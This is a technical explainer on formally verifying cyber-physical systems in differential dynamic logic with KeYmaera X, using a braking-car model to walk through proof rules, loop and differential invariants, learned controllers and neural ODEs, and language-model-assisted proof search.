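# Formal verification of cyber-physical systems with learned dynamics and nondeterminism

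## What has to be proved, and how the system is written down

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software controls a physical process, such as a car with automatic braking, an insulin pump, or an aircraft that avoids other aircraft. The software runs in discrete steps, reading sensors, computing and issuing a command in each one. Between commands, the physical process continues to change, as described by differential equations. A model that combines these discrete steps and continuous changes is called a hybrid system. Formally verifying it means proving, by the rules of a logic, that it never enters a state its designers want to exclude.

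Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is one logic made for such proofs. André Platzer introduced it in 2007, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. In *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, Platzer (2025) lists applications that include the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system ACAS X, obstacle avoidance by ground robots, and the Federal Railroad Administration's model of train control.

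A car approaching an obstacle on a straight road illustrates what such a proof involves. The car has position x and speed v, and the obstacle is at position m. The brakes slow the car at a rate b, the engine can speed it up at a rate A, and the controller chooses between braking and accelerating at least once every T seconds. The car must never pass the obstacle, so x ≤ m has to hold at every moment.

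A controller cannot choose its commands from that condition alone. Under full braking a car travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops, so at 20 metres per second, with b = 5, it needs 40 metres. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the obstacle still satisfies x ≤ m, but no command can prevent a collision. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a car that follows another and brakes too late. The controller's mistake was to keep accelerating earlier, before anything had gone wrong. A proof therefore has to cover everything that can follow from each command.

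Road tests and simulations can find such a mistake but cannot rule it out, because position and speed take infinitely many values. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a proof covers every possible execution of the model but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

### The car as a hybrid program

dL describes a hybrid system as a hybrid program, which is an ordinary small programming language with differential equations added. The car looks like this:

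```
car ≡ ( ( a := −b  ∪  (?S; a := A) );
        t := 0;
        { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*

S   ≡ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ m
```

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The language has seven constructs, and modeling the car requires six of them.

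| Construct | Effect | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | sets x to the value of e at once | `a := −b` applies the brakes |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true, ends the run if Q is false | `?S` permits acceleration only with enough room ahead |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | changes x along the equation for any length of time during which Q stays true | the motion between two commands |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β | command first, motion afterwards |
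| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β | brake or accelerate |
| `x := *` | sets x to an arbitrary real number | a finer choice of acceleration (below) |
| `α*` | repeats α any finite number of times, zero included | a drive of any length |

When a test fails, the run ends and is excluded from consideration; the program does not switch to another branch. If the car chooses to accelerate when S is false, that run is discarded, leaving only the runs in which it brakes. If a program's tests always fail, it has no runs, so any claim about "all its runs" is trivially true. A test on the controller, such as `?S`, is an obligation that the real software has to meet, whereas a test on the surroundings, such as a limit on how fast an obstacle moves, is an assumption. The proof does not cover cases where that assumption is false.

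The formula S adds the distance the car covers if it accelerates for a whole cycle of T seconds to the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. Take the earlier car at 20 metres per second with b = 5, and let A = 2 and T = 0.5. It covers 10.25 metres in the cycle, reaches 21 metres per second and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the obstacle, this car is safe but must not accelerate, because it would then need 54.35 metres.

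The formula after the ampersand is the domain of the differential equation, the region in which the motion has to stay. The condition v ≥ 0 is there because brakes bring a car to rest and do not drive it backwards. The condition t ≤ T limits how long the motion can last. The program resets the clock t before each stretch of motion, which has to end by the time t reaches T so that the controller can run. Without such a limit, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, the robot would not be safe, because its control might never run.

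An engineer could also let the motion end when an event occurs, such as the car nearing the last point at which it can brake. Platzer (2025) compares the two designs. The event-triggered model is easier to verify because the controller only has to react, not predict what an acceleration will do over the next T seconds. The model with a clock is easier to build because no sensor can check for an event continuously.

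The car above can choose between only two accelerations. To allow everything in between, the model can use `a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)`, followed by a test that the chosen value leaves room to stop. The assignment picks any real number, and the tests discard the unsuitable ones. Platzer's 2012 survey derives `x := *` from the other constructs by letting x increase or decrease at rate 1 for any length of time, so that it can end at any value. Later grammars, such as the one in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), list it as a construct in its own right.

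### What the model leaves open

The model does not specify how long the motion lasts, which option is chosen, what value an arbitrary assignment gives, or how many repetitions occur. Engineers include this nondeterminism on purpose.

Timing is one reason. The car's controller may act after a millisecond or after the full T seconds, and the delay can vary from cycle to cycle, so a proof about the model still holds if the processor sometimes runs late, as long as no cycle takes longer than T.

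The surroundings are another source of nondeterminism, since nobody knows whether the car in front will brake. Mitsch and colleagues let an obstacle choose any acceleration, and they treat a position sensor as returning an arbitrary value within its error range. They also use nondeterminism to simplify the model of a robot among many obstacles. The robot has to avoid the nearest one, but instead of modelling how it finds that obstacle, their program picks an arbitrary obstacle and tests the distance to it. Safety must hold whichever obstacle the program picks, so it holds for the nearest. Nondeterminism can also replace unmodelled physics. In Platzer's model of a bouncing ball, the line `c := *; ?(0 ≤ c < 1)` lets the ball keep an unknown fraction c of its speed at each bounce, so the model doesn't need a theory of friction.

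The remaining reason is to give whoever writes the software more freedom. The car's program specifies which commands are permissible, but not which one to give. The set of permissible commands in each state is called the control envelope, and a controller that always stays inside it inherits the safety proof. Prebet and Platzer (2026) describe this step in terms of refinement in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*. A concrete program refines a looser one if every state it can reach is also reachable by the looser one, so anything true after all runs of the looser program is also true after all runs of the concrete one. Switching to a better sensor or a faster algorithm therefore need not mean repeating the verification.

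Nondeterministic choice carries no information about how often anything happens, so the line `a := −b ∪ (?S; a := A)` does not mean that the car brakes half of the time. A proof about all runs has to cover a run that would occur once in a billion drives just as it covers an ordinary one. The result is therefore stronger than a small probability of collision, and it needs no data on frequencies. It is also harder to get, because one possible bad run, however unlikely, is enough to make the proof fail. Sensor noise is difficult to model this way. If errors follow a bell curve, no error is too large to occur, so a nondeterministic model has to assume a cut-off or admit runs in which the sensor is useless. Platzer's survey treats stochastic hybrid systems, whose models do contain probabilities, as a separate class with its own logic.

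### After all runs, after some run

A dL formula specifies what the car must do by attaching a program to a condition. A state assigns a real number to every variable, and a program is represented as a set of pairs, each containing a run's starting state and a state where that run can end. The box formula `[α]φ` is true in a state if φ is true in every state that α can reach from there. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩φ` is true if φ is true in at least one of those reachable states. Each can be defined from the other, because φ is true after some run exactly when it is not false after every run.

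The car's safety property is then a single formula:

```
A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  →  [car] x ≤ m
```

The formula means that if the car starts with room to brake, then after every run of the program it has not passed the obstacle. The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) requires the stopping distance given above, v²/(2b), to be no more than the distance to the obstacle, m − x. The proof must show that the formula is valid, meaning true in all states. Since A, b, T and m are symbols too, "all states" includes all their values, so one proof covers every car and every obstacle that the model fits. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, the project's web page on the logic, gives the same formula for a train, with m as the end of the track that a control centre has assigned to it.

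The box concerns only the states in which runs end, but a proof for all of those states covers the whole drive. The motion may stop after any length of time, so every moment of a drive is the last moment of some shorter run. The proof therefore also rules out a car that passes the obstacle and then comes back.

Platzer's 2025 article includes a car without the test S, which chooses freely, once, between accelerations A and −b and then keeps moving. Its safety formula requires A to be negative, meaning that both choices must brake the car.

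A car that never moves is safe as well, which is why the diamond is worth having. With v ≥ 0, A > 0 and T > 0, one would like this to be true:

```
∀p ∃m ⟨car⟩ x ≥ p
```

For every point p on the road, there is a position of the obstacle that lets the car reach p. The 2012 survey includes a formula of this form alongside the safety property to show that the controller does not ensure safety merely by keeping the car still.

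The diamond counts a goal as reachable if some combination of the open choices leads to it, even when some of those choices belong to other drivers. The box requires a property to hold for every combination. An engineer often needs to separate the controller's choices from those of its environment. Nesting the two operators helps, since `[α]⟨β⟩φ` states that whatever α does, β can still bring the system to φ. When the two sides choose against each other, an engineer can use differential game logic, an extension of dL that assigns each decision to one of two players and can express which player has a winning strategy.

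### Soundness, invariants and the time horizon

A calculus is a set of axioms and proof rules for deriving formulas. A rule is sound if its conclusion is valid whenever its premises are, and a calculus built from sound rules proves nothing false. Platzer (2012) calls soundness surprisingly difficult to achieve for hybrid systems. A logic is appealing because people need to check only a small number of elementary rules, once. Soundness ensures that a proved theorem is true of the model, but not that the model matches the real car. If worn brakes deliver less than the b assumed in the model, the car may still hit the obstacle even though the theorem remains true.

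The proof for a loop such as the car's relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after every pass through controller and motion. The safety condition x ≤ m is not itself an invariant, because a car at x = m with a speed of 20 metres per second satisfies it but violates it an instant later. The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) excludes this state, and Feng and colleagues use it, together with the assumptions on the parameters, as the invariant for their train.

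Because `α*` sets no limit on the number of repetitions, a proof by invariant covers a drive of any length, so its time horizon is unbounded. (T is the longest gap between two decisions, not the time horizon.) Other methods compute forward from the starting states and stop after a fixed time, so their guarantees are bounded. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) criticises methods that analyse a neural network together with its physical surroundings because their guarantees often cover only seconds, and argues that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. With T = 0.1 seconds, a ten-second guarantee covers 100 decisions if they are as far apart as T allows, while an hour of driving takes 36,000. A bounded guarantee can still be right for a manoeuvre that ends, such as a single emergency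 stop.

### Where learning enters

So far we have assumed that a person wrote every line of the program. But the controller, the perception component, a parameter in the equations, or the equations themselves can be learned from data. Each case leaves different parts of the model written by hand, so each needs a different verification method.

**The controller.** A neural network may choose the acceleration a. The physics and the envelope stay the same, so it remains to prove that the network's commands lie inside the envelope. Teuber and colleagues do this for a car that follows another. They prove a nondeterministic controller safe in dL, then check the network against it in every state that satisfies the invariant. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) likewise uses refinement to transfer safety from one program to another. The network and the motion can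 also be analysed together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites researchers who did so for an emergency-braking system whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. Proving properties of the network alone, without an envelope, establishes little about the system's safety, because those properties ignore how each command affects the network's next input.

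**Perception.** A network may instead estimate the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, so that the controller tests S with an estimate d in place of m − x. If the error is at most e, the program can model the estimate as `d := *; ?(−e ≤ d − (m − x) ≤ e)`. Justifying e is the hard part, because no formula defines which images show an obstacle at 40 metres. There is therefore no precise property of the network to prove, and the evidence for e has to come from measurement. Because of difficulties like this, the 2026 paper recommends focusing verification on components for which someone can write an explicit specification.

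In the **parameter** case, the form of the equations is known but some of the numbers are not. In one of Feng and colleagues' train models, the driver commands an acceleration u and the train's actual acceleration is v′ = θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. Worn brakes would lower θ, and a steady slope would shift φ. The proof treats bounds on both as symbols, and the controller assumes the weakest braking that the current bounds allow. As measurements tighten the bounds during the journey, the envelope widens and no new proof is needed. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. A further model, which lies between this case and the last one, replaces the constant φ with an unknown function f(x), the slope of the track at each position. It assumes a limit on how much f can change per metre.

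**The right-hand side of the equations.** Tyres on a wet road, or a drone in gusty air, may follow no equation that anyone can write down with confidence. One can then fit the entire right-hand side to data, and a common form for it is the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They started from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input: h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), w), where w stands for the trained weights. This is also how the simplest numerical method steps along a differential equation. With more layers and smaller steps one arrives at

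```
dh/dt = f(h, t, w)
```

where the network f gives the rate of change of the state h, and a numerical solver computes the path. Chen and colleagues meant h to be the hidden state of a network. If it is the state of a machine, the same construction becomes a model of physical motion, and *DyNODE* (2020) uses it so for control. In the car, v′ = a would give way to v′ = f(x, v, a, w).

In a hybrid program, this is written like any other differential equation, but its right-hand side is hard to analyze. Even the small network that Chen and colleagues use in one of their experiments, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, makes each component of the equation a sum of 20 nonlinear terms, and the solution has no formula from which to read off a stopping distance. A numerical solver follows the equation only to within a tolerance and from one starting state at a time, so its output can't replace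 a formula. Even an exact solution would describe the car as the network models it, which differs from the real car by an amount that training does not reveal. A proof can replace the network with a simple known equation plus a bounded error, or it can compute a set large enough to contain every path the learned equation allows. The second approach still does not account for the difference between the network and the car.

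## How the proof rules work, and a loop proved step by step

To develop a calculus, a logician chooses a language, defines what its formulas mean, writes an axiom for each construct, proves the axioms sound, and asks whether they are enough to prove every true formula. In dL, the meaning of a program is a set of pairs of starting and ending states, and the axioms follow closely from that meaning.

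### One axiom per construct

Platzer (2012), in *Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives these axioms for the box:

```
[:=]   [x := e]φ(x)    ↔   φ(e)
[?]    [?Q]φ           ↔   (Q → φ)
[∪]    [α ∪ β]φ        ↔   [α]φ ∧ [β]φ
[;]    [α; β]φ         ↔   [α][β]φ
[′]    [x′ = f(x)]φ    ↔   ∀t≥0 [x := y(t)]φ     (y solves the equation, starting at x)
```

The assignment axiom makes x ≤ m true after `x := x + 5` exactly when x + 5 ≤ m was true before. A test becomes an assumption, because φ only has to hold after runs that pass it. A choice becomes two obligations, one for each branch, and a sequence becomes one box inside another. The axiom for differential equations replaces the equation with an assignment of its solution y(t), and φ must hold for every duration t. If the equation has a domain, φ has to hold only for durations throughout which the solution stays inside it. After the arbitrary assignment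 `x := *`, φ must hold for every value of x, so the axiom is `[x := *]φ ↔ ∀x φ`.

To prove such an axiom sound, we compare both sides with the definition of the program. The end states of α ∪ β are the end states of α together with those of β. So φ holds in all of them exactly when it holds in all end states of α and all end states of β, which is the right-hand side.

Each axiom, applied from left to right, replaces a program with smaller ones or removes it. Platzer explained in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (2008) that he chose programs over the more common hybrid automata for this reason. A hybrid automaton is a graph whose nodes contain differential equations and whose edges represent switches between them. A proof about the graph does not split into proofs about its parts, because proving the "accelerate" and "brake" nodes safe separately would leave out the edges that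 connect them.

The assignment axiom has a side condition that its substitution must not move a variable into the scope of a program that changes it. Suppose a program stores a car's speed v in u and then resets v to zero. The claim that u is zero afterwards, `[u := v][v := 0] u = 0`, is true only if the car was already standing still. Replacing u by v would give `[v := 0] v = 0`, which is always true, so a prover that made this replacement would "prove" that every car is at rest. Side conditions like this one were a main source of complexity in early provers for dL.

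### A proof that finds its own condition

Platzer's survey uses the axioms on a car that does nothing but brake. The claim is that a car starting at x ≤ m with v ≥ 0 stays at x ≤ m. Each line below is equivalent to the one above it:

```
[a := −b; x′ = v, v′ = a] x ≤ m
[a := −b][x′ = v, v′ = a] x ≤ m                   by [;]
[a := −b] ∀t≥0 [x := x + vt + at²/2] x ≤ m        by [′]
[a := −b] ∀t≥0  x + vt + at²/2 ≤ m                by [:=]
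∀t≥0  x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m                          by [:=]
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)                                    by arithmetic
```

The claim is false as it stands, and the last line contains the assumption that would make it true. The expression x + vt − bt²/2 is largest at t = v/b, the moment the car stops, where it equals x + v²/(2b). Requiring this to be at most m gives the familiar braking condition.

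The arithmetic in the last step uses quantifier elimination, a procedure due to Tarski that turns any formula built from polynomials and quantifiers over the real numbers into an equivalent one without quantifiers. The procedure always terminates, but Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) warn in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial on the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A realistic braking equation, with brake torque, mass, static friction, rolling friction and air drag, adds five variables. Their tutorial instead lets the deceleration take any value between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. This adds only one variable and covers the detailed model as long as its deceleration stays in that range. Quantifier elimination also handles only polynomials, so it does not cover the exponential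 functions inside many neural networks.

### Induction for the loop

The remaining construct is repetition. One axiom unwinds it:

```
[*]    [α*]φ   ↔   φ ∧ [α][α*]φ
```

Each use exposes one more pass through the loop and leaves the loop in place. Unwinding it N times and checking the result is a good way to find bugs, but no N is large enough for a drive of arbitrary length. For that one needs induction:

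```
J  →  [α]J
-----------
J  →  [α*]J
```

If one pass through the program leads from any state satisfying J only to states satisfying J, then so does any number of passes.

For the car, take J to be the braking condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The starting condition contains it, and it implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative and b is positive. The constants keep their assumptions A ≥ 0 and b > 0 throughout, since the program never assigns to them. That leaves the pass through controller and motion:

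```
J  →  [ (a := −b ∪ (?S; a := A)); t := 0;
        { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } ] J
```

The axioms for sequence and choice split this into a goal for braking and a goal for accelerating.

**Braking.** After s seconds the speed is v − bs and the position is x + vs − bs²/2. J then requires

```
(v − bs)²   ≤   2b(m − x − vs + bs²/2)
```

Multiplying out gives v² − 2bvs + b²s² on the left and 2b(m − x) − 2bvs + b²s² on the right. The terms containing s cancel, leaving v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is J before the motion started. Full braking therefore leaves the car's safety margin unchanged.

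**Accelerating.** Now the speed after s seconds is v + As and the position is x + vs + As²/2. After division by 2b, J requires

```
x + vs + As²/2 + (v + As)²/(2b)   ≤   m      for all s with 0 ≤ s ≤ T
```

Since v and A are not negative, the left side never decreases as s grows, so it is enough to check s = T. At s = T the inequality is the test S, which the test axiom added to the assumptions. This closes the last goal, so the car is safe for every drive, every cycle time T and any brakes with b > 0.

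Quesel and colleagues derive the same test by integration and write it in a form that is easier to interpret. Expanding (v + AT)² and collecting terms gives

```
v²/(2b)  +  (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)   ≤   m − x
```

The car may accelerate only if the free distance ahead is at least v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(AT²/2 + Tv). The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed, and the second adds the distance covered in one cycle of acceleration, AT²/2 + Tv, and the extra braking distance needed to shed the speed gained. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs 40 metres to stop and covers 2.01 metres in the cycle, so it may accelerate only if about 42.81 metres are free. With the same brakes and a cycle of half a second, it would need 54.35 metres, over eleven metres more.

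Quesel and colleagues also warn against adding a fixed safety margin to the simpler test v²/(2b) ≤ m − x. The extra distance grows with the speed, so no constant is large enough for all cars.

### The proof without T

If the modeller forgets the condition t ≤ T, the braking goal still closes because its inequality doesn't depend on how long the motion lasts, but the accelerating goal doesn't close because its inequality must now hold for all s ≥ 0. When A > 0, the left side of that inequality grows without limit, so quantifier elimination returns "false" in every state. The only test that would fix this is one that never permits acceleration.

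For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with 50 metres of free road passes the test for T = 0.1. If it then accelerates for 0.4 seconds because nothing makes the controller run again, it covers 8.16 metres and reaches 20.8 metres per second. It now needs 43.26 metres to stop, but only 41.84 metres of free road remain.

A prover can often produce such a case automatically. Quesel and colleagues gave KeYmaera a model of a car with no restriction on accelerating, and the tool generated a counterexample in which the car starts 23 metres before a stop sign at a speed of 986 and is 75.79 metres past it a tenth of a second later. The speed is unrealistic, but the model allowed it. The failed proof also left an open goal that, after some algebra, was almost the missing braking condition.

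A wrong model can also let a proof succeed even when the controller is unsafe. The tutorial's cruise control must keep v below a set speed. Its first model includes that limit in the domain of the differential equation, where it is meant to trigger the controller. The proof succeeds, but it also succeeds with a controller that always accelerates, because time in the model stops at the speed limit. Adding a second copy of the equation for speeds at or above the limit fixes this, because the motion can then continue and only the controller can prevent a violation. A reviewer can easily test any verified model for this kind of flaw by swapping in a controller known to be bad and checking that the proof fails.

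To prove a diamond property of a loop, induction has to use a quantity n that decreases. Suppose that from every state where φ(n) holds and n > 0, some run of α leads to a state where φ(n − 1) holds. Then some number of repetitions of α reaches a state with n ≤ 0. If n is the remaining distance in suitable units, a rule of this kind proves that the car can reach its destination.

### Equations without a usable solution

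The car was easy because its solutions are polynomials. Let air drag slow it as well, so that v′ = −b − cv² with c ≥ 0. The solution now contains a tangent, and quantifier elimination no longer applies. Differential invariants avoid the solution altogether:

```
Q  →  (F)′  with f(x) in place of x′
-------------------------------------
F  →  [x′ = f(x) & Q] F
```

Here (F)′ is the formula obtained by differentiating both sides of F. If F is e ≤ g, then (F)′ is e′ ≤ g′. If e ≤ g is true at the start and e never grows faster than g, it stays true. This is also induction, with an infinitesimal step instead of a pass through a loop.

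For v² ≤ 2b(m − x), the left side changes at the rate 2v·v′ and the right side at −2b·x′. Putting in the equations with drag, the condition is

```
−2bv − 2cv³   ≤   −2bv
```

This is true because v ≥ 0 throughout the domain. The invariant therefore holds for drag of any strength, and the proof doesn't require knowing how the car actually moves. Without drag, both sides are equal, which is the cancellation found above by multiplying out.

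Often F is true along the whole motion but the rule cannot prove it directly. Suppose a car starts at x = x₀ with v ≥ 0 and follows x′ = v, v′ = A, where A ≥ 0 and there is no domain restriction. The car never falls behind x₀, but to prove this the rule requires x′ ≥ 0, that is v ≥ 0, and we assumed v ≥ 0 only at the start. A **differential cut** first proves that v ≥ 0 is an invariant, using v′ = A ≥ 0, and then adds it to the domain, where the rule can use it. This removes no behaviour, since the first step showed that v ≥ 0 holds throughout every run. In ordinary logic such lemmas save work, but Gentzen proved that they can always be eliminated. This is not true of differential cuts, since Platzer proved that some properties of differential equations cannot be proved without them.

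A **differential ghost** is a new variable with an equation of its own, added for the sake of the proof. Let a car coast with v′ = −kv, where k > 0. Its speed falls but never reaches zero, so v > 0 is an invariant, and yet the rule fails, because it would require −kv ≥ 0. Add a variable y with y′ = ky/2 and start it so that vy² = 1. The rate of change of vy² is

```
−kv·y²  +  2vy·(ky/2)   =   0
```

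so vy² stays at 1, which is impossible unless v is positive. The ghost grows just fast enough to balance the decay. Adding it is sound as long as it does not influence the original variables and its solution lasts as long as theirs. Ghosts also add proving power, as Platzer showed, even for someone who already has cuts.

### Completeness without a decision procedure

No calculus, including this one, can derive every true dL formula. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and it holds even for programs without differential equations and for differential equations without programs. We can still ask what the calculus could derive if we gave it all the truths of a simpler kind.

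In his 2008 article, Platzer proved that dL can derive every valid formula from valid formulas about differential equations alone. He wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first such result for a logic of hybrid systems. In 2012 he proved that true statements about discrete programs also suffice. Together, the theorems mean that combining software with motion creates no difficulty of its own. Anyone who can reason about the differential equations can reason about the whole system without adding to dL's rules for loops, choices and other constructs.

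Neither theorem yields an algorithm that decides whether a model is safe. Both assume a set of truths that no computer can provide in full. Quesel and colleagues note that safety of hybrid systems is not even semidecidable, which means that no program can confirm every safe system as safe, even with unlimited time. For some restricted classes, such as timed automata, where every continuous variable is a clock, a tool can decide which states the system reaches. A model that tracks a car's position is outside that class because position is not a clock.

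Once someone has written down the invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x), every remaining step of the car proof is mechanical, and later work showed that dL can decide whether a proposed polynomial condition is an invariant of a polynomial differential equation. Finding the right invariant is still open-ended, so a failed proof may mean that the system is unsafe, that the invariant is too weak, or just that the arithmetic is taking too long.

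### How much of the prover must be right

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. The original KeYmaera implemented its rules as algorithms that matched patterns and tested side conditions, such as the one on assignment. For the solution axiom, the code had to check that t was a new variable, that y solved the equation, and that y started at x. A mistake in any of these checks could make KeYmaera accept a proof of a false statement.

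Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, moved all such checks to one place. In this version the choice axiom is a single concrete formula,

```
[a ∪ b]p  ↔  [a]p ∧ [b]p
```

where a, b and p are symbols without fixed meaning. To use it, the prover replaces the symbols by actual programs and formulas everywhere at once, and this one operation, uniform substitution, refuses any replacement that would move a variable under a program that changes it. The example with u and v fails there. Axioms become data that a programmer can copy from the paper, and only uniform substitution and the renaming of variables have to know anything about the language. Platzer puts the core of KeYmaera X at 2.5% of the size of KeYmaera's. Searching for proofs takes far more code, but errors in that code can only cost time, because every step still passes through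 the core.

The small core is also easier to extend. *Refinement* is the relation by which a concrete controller inherits the safety of a looser one, and it has its own logic. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) reports that adding this logic to the core took four hours and about 300 lines of code, most of them for the new axioms. The theory needed more care, because the new calculus gives derivatives a finer meaning under which some older refinement rules are unsound.

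One large component, quantifier elimination, stays outside the core and usually runs in external software such as Mathematica or Z3. Qian and Platzer (2026) point out in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* that most such procedures return an answer without a proof. A KeYmaera X theorem about the car therefore depends on both the core and the arithmetic solver being correct.

### What runs without a human

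KeYmaera already searched for invariants automatically and found simple ones, such as v ≥ 0 for a car that cannot reverse. Larger models still take manual work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a proof about a controller from Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles. After the researchers split the problem into cases, a built-in tactic (a small program that applies proof rules) proved that most parts of the invariant were differential invariants. Two parts needed further splits on the sign of the acceleration, followed by algebra. The proof that the vehicle can reach its target treats initial speeds below, inside and above the desired range separately. Recent releases of KeYmaera X had also dropped several tactics that older proofs relied on, so the old scripts no longer ran and the researchers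 had to redo those proofs from scratch.

Language models now do some of this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 first analysed a problem and then proposed a proof script, which KeYmaera X ran. If the script failed, KeYmaera X returned the point of failure, the model summarised the lessons from it, and the cycle repeated. A wrong proposal leads to another round but cannot produce a false theorem.

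The five case studies attempted in differential game logic were a predator-prey population, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear coolant system, and an oscillator. Each was allowed eight runs and 24 dollars of model use.

| Method | Case studies proved |
|---|---|
| Existing automation in KeYmaera X | 0 of 5 |
| Language model with the full history of its attempts | 2 of 5 |
| Language model with a summary after each attempt | 5 of 5 |

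The coolant problem had taken a human expert three days. In the population problem, a forest department may add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep both species above a minimum forever. It can do this by topping both populations up to the equilibrium, where neither changes. The ordinary rule for differential invariants does not prove that the equilibrium persists, because it requires the rates of change to be zero throughout the domain, and they are zero only at that point. The model's 49-line script used a rarer rule, which requires the derivatives to be zero only where the invariant holds, together with a loop invariant that keeps each population between its minimum and its equilibrium. A 2025 competition for verification tools included a problem with the same kind of equations, but over only 3.64 units of time.

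This is strong evidence that finding invariants no longer requires an expert, though we can't infer much about the tool's success rate on a new problem from five chosen by its developers. In another experiment, Kabra and colleagues left out some starting assumptions and had the pipeline construct a control envelope from an informal description. It succeeded in four of the five cases. KeYmaera X checked that a controller inside the envelope never loses and never gets stuck, but the user still has to judge whether the envelope matches what they had in mind.

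Qian and Platzer instead used theory to make proofs mechanical for one class of problems. They consider linear differential equations x′ = Mx with a fixed matrix M of rational numbers, a closed and bounded set of starting states, a finite time horizon, and a safe region described by strict linear inequalities. dL can prove every true safety statement in this class, so its completeness here is absolute rather than relative. Each inequality in an invariant needs at most n derivatives, where n is the number of variables, whereas the bound for polynomial equations is doubly exponential. All remaining arithmetic is linear, and linear arithmetic has efficient procedures that do return proofs.

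Their argument starts from a numerical approximation of the solution and adds two ghost variables that grow according to linear equations. These variables bound the approximation error, and the invariant is that the true state stays within that bound of the approximation. Strict inequalities matter because they leave room between the reachable states and the edge of the safe region for the error of a sufficiently accurate approximation. KeYmaera X can use the same method to certify reachable sets computed by other tools.

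The braking car belongs to this class if we treat its acceleration as a third variable that stays constant. A machine can then automatically find a proof of a statement such as "from 50 to 60 metres away, at 19 to 21 metres per second, with a = −5, the car stays short of the obstacle for the next ten seconds". Each of four features puts the theorem proved by hand above outside the class: it covers all speeds, all brakes and drives of any length, and its invariant contains v².

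## Why a first calculus may omit learned equations and repetition

A calculus for hybrid systems can include repetition. The one Platzer published for dL in 2008 already had rules for the repetition operator α*. Some other logics for physical or neural systems lack α*, and a few have no differential equations. Their designers chose to omit these features, but rarely because the proofs would have been too hard.

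### What other logics cover

Neves, Proença and Souza (2025), in *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation*, designed a small language for hybrid systems with random behaviour. A program can follow a differential equation for a stated time, assign a value, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and combine these steps with sequence, `if` and `while`. The language has no nondeterministic choice, assignment (`x := *`) or repetition (α*). They say they kept the grammar small for simplicity, so that they could focus on the core of stochastic hybrid computation.

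With this choice, a program has exactly one run once the random numbers are fixed, so an interpreter can execute it and plot the result. An interpreter can't do this with α*, because the program doesn't determine when the repetition stops. However, this choice also requires every duration to have a value or a probability distribution, so the calculus can't model a controller that may run up to T seconds late with no known distribution of delays. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* describes support for nondeterminism as crucial for systems without a fixed clock cycle.

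Neves and colleagues also object to the algebraic basis of dL's probabilistic extension. It rests on Kleene algebra, an algebra of programs built from sequence, choice and repetition, which they consider fundamentally limited for programs that never terminate. A small example shows the kind of trouble that can arise. In dL, the loop "while Q, do α" is

```
(?Q; α)*; ?¬Q
```

If Q is always true, the final test always fails and the program has no runs, so a controller written to run forever would count as safe whatever it did. The car's program avoids this by omitting the exit test after the star, which lets a run end after any pass.

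Quantitative logics for neural networks have a different purpose. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for training a network to satisfy a specification. A tool translates the specification into a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and training reduces that number. The formulas contain connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", but no programs or differential equations. The theorem that connects the loss to provability covers only propositional specifications.

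*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) is about the training process itself. Its logic is a "hybrid modal logic", where "hybrid" refers to a family of modal logics, not to physical motion. The paper cites the complexity of formal proofs as the reason for leaving out the full power of equational reasoning, but this omission does not concern equations of motion or repetition.

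*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls language support for verifying systems with neural controllers a nascent field. VNN-LIB, the standard format for questions about networks, describes conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single network. For a car's controller, it can express "if the obstacle is near, the output is at most −5", but not what happens after the car has moved and the network receives its next input.

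*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest argument for omitting repetition at first. It begins with a logic whose only programs are assignments, then adds loops by a general construction. The designer of a new logic can therefore concentrate on what is specific to that logic and use the construction for the rest.

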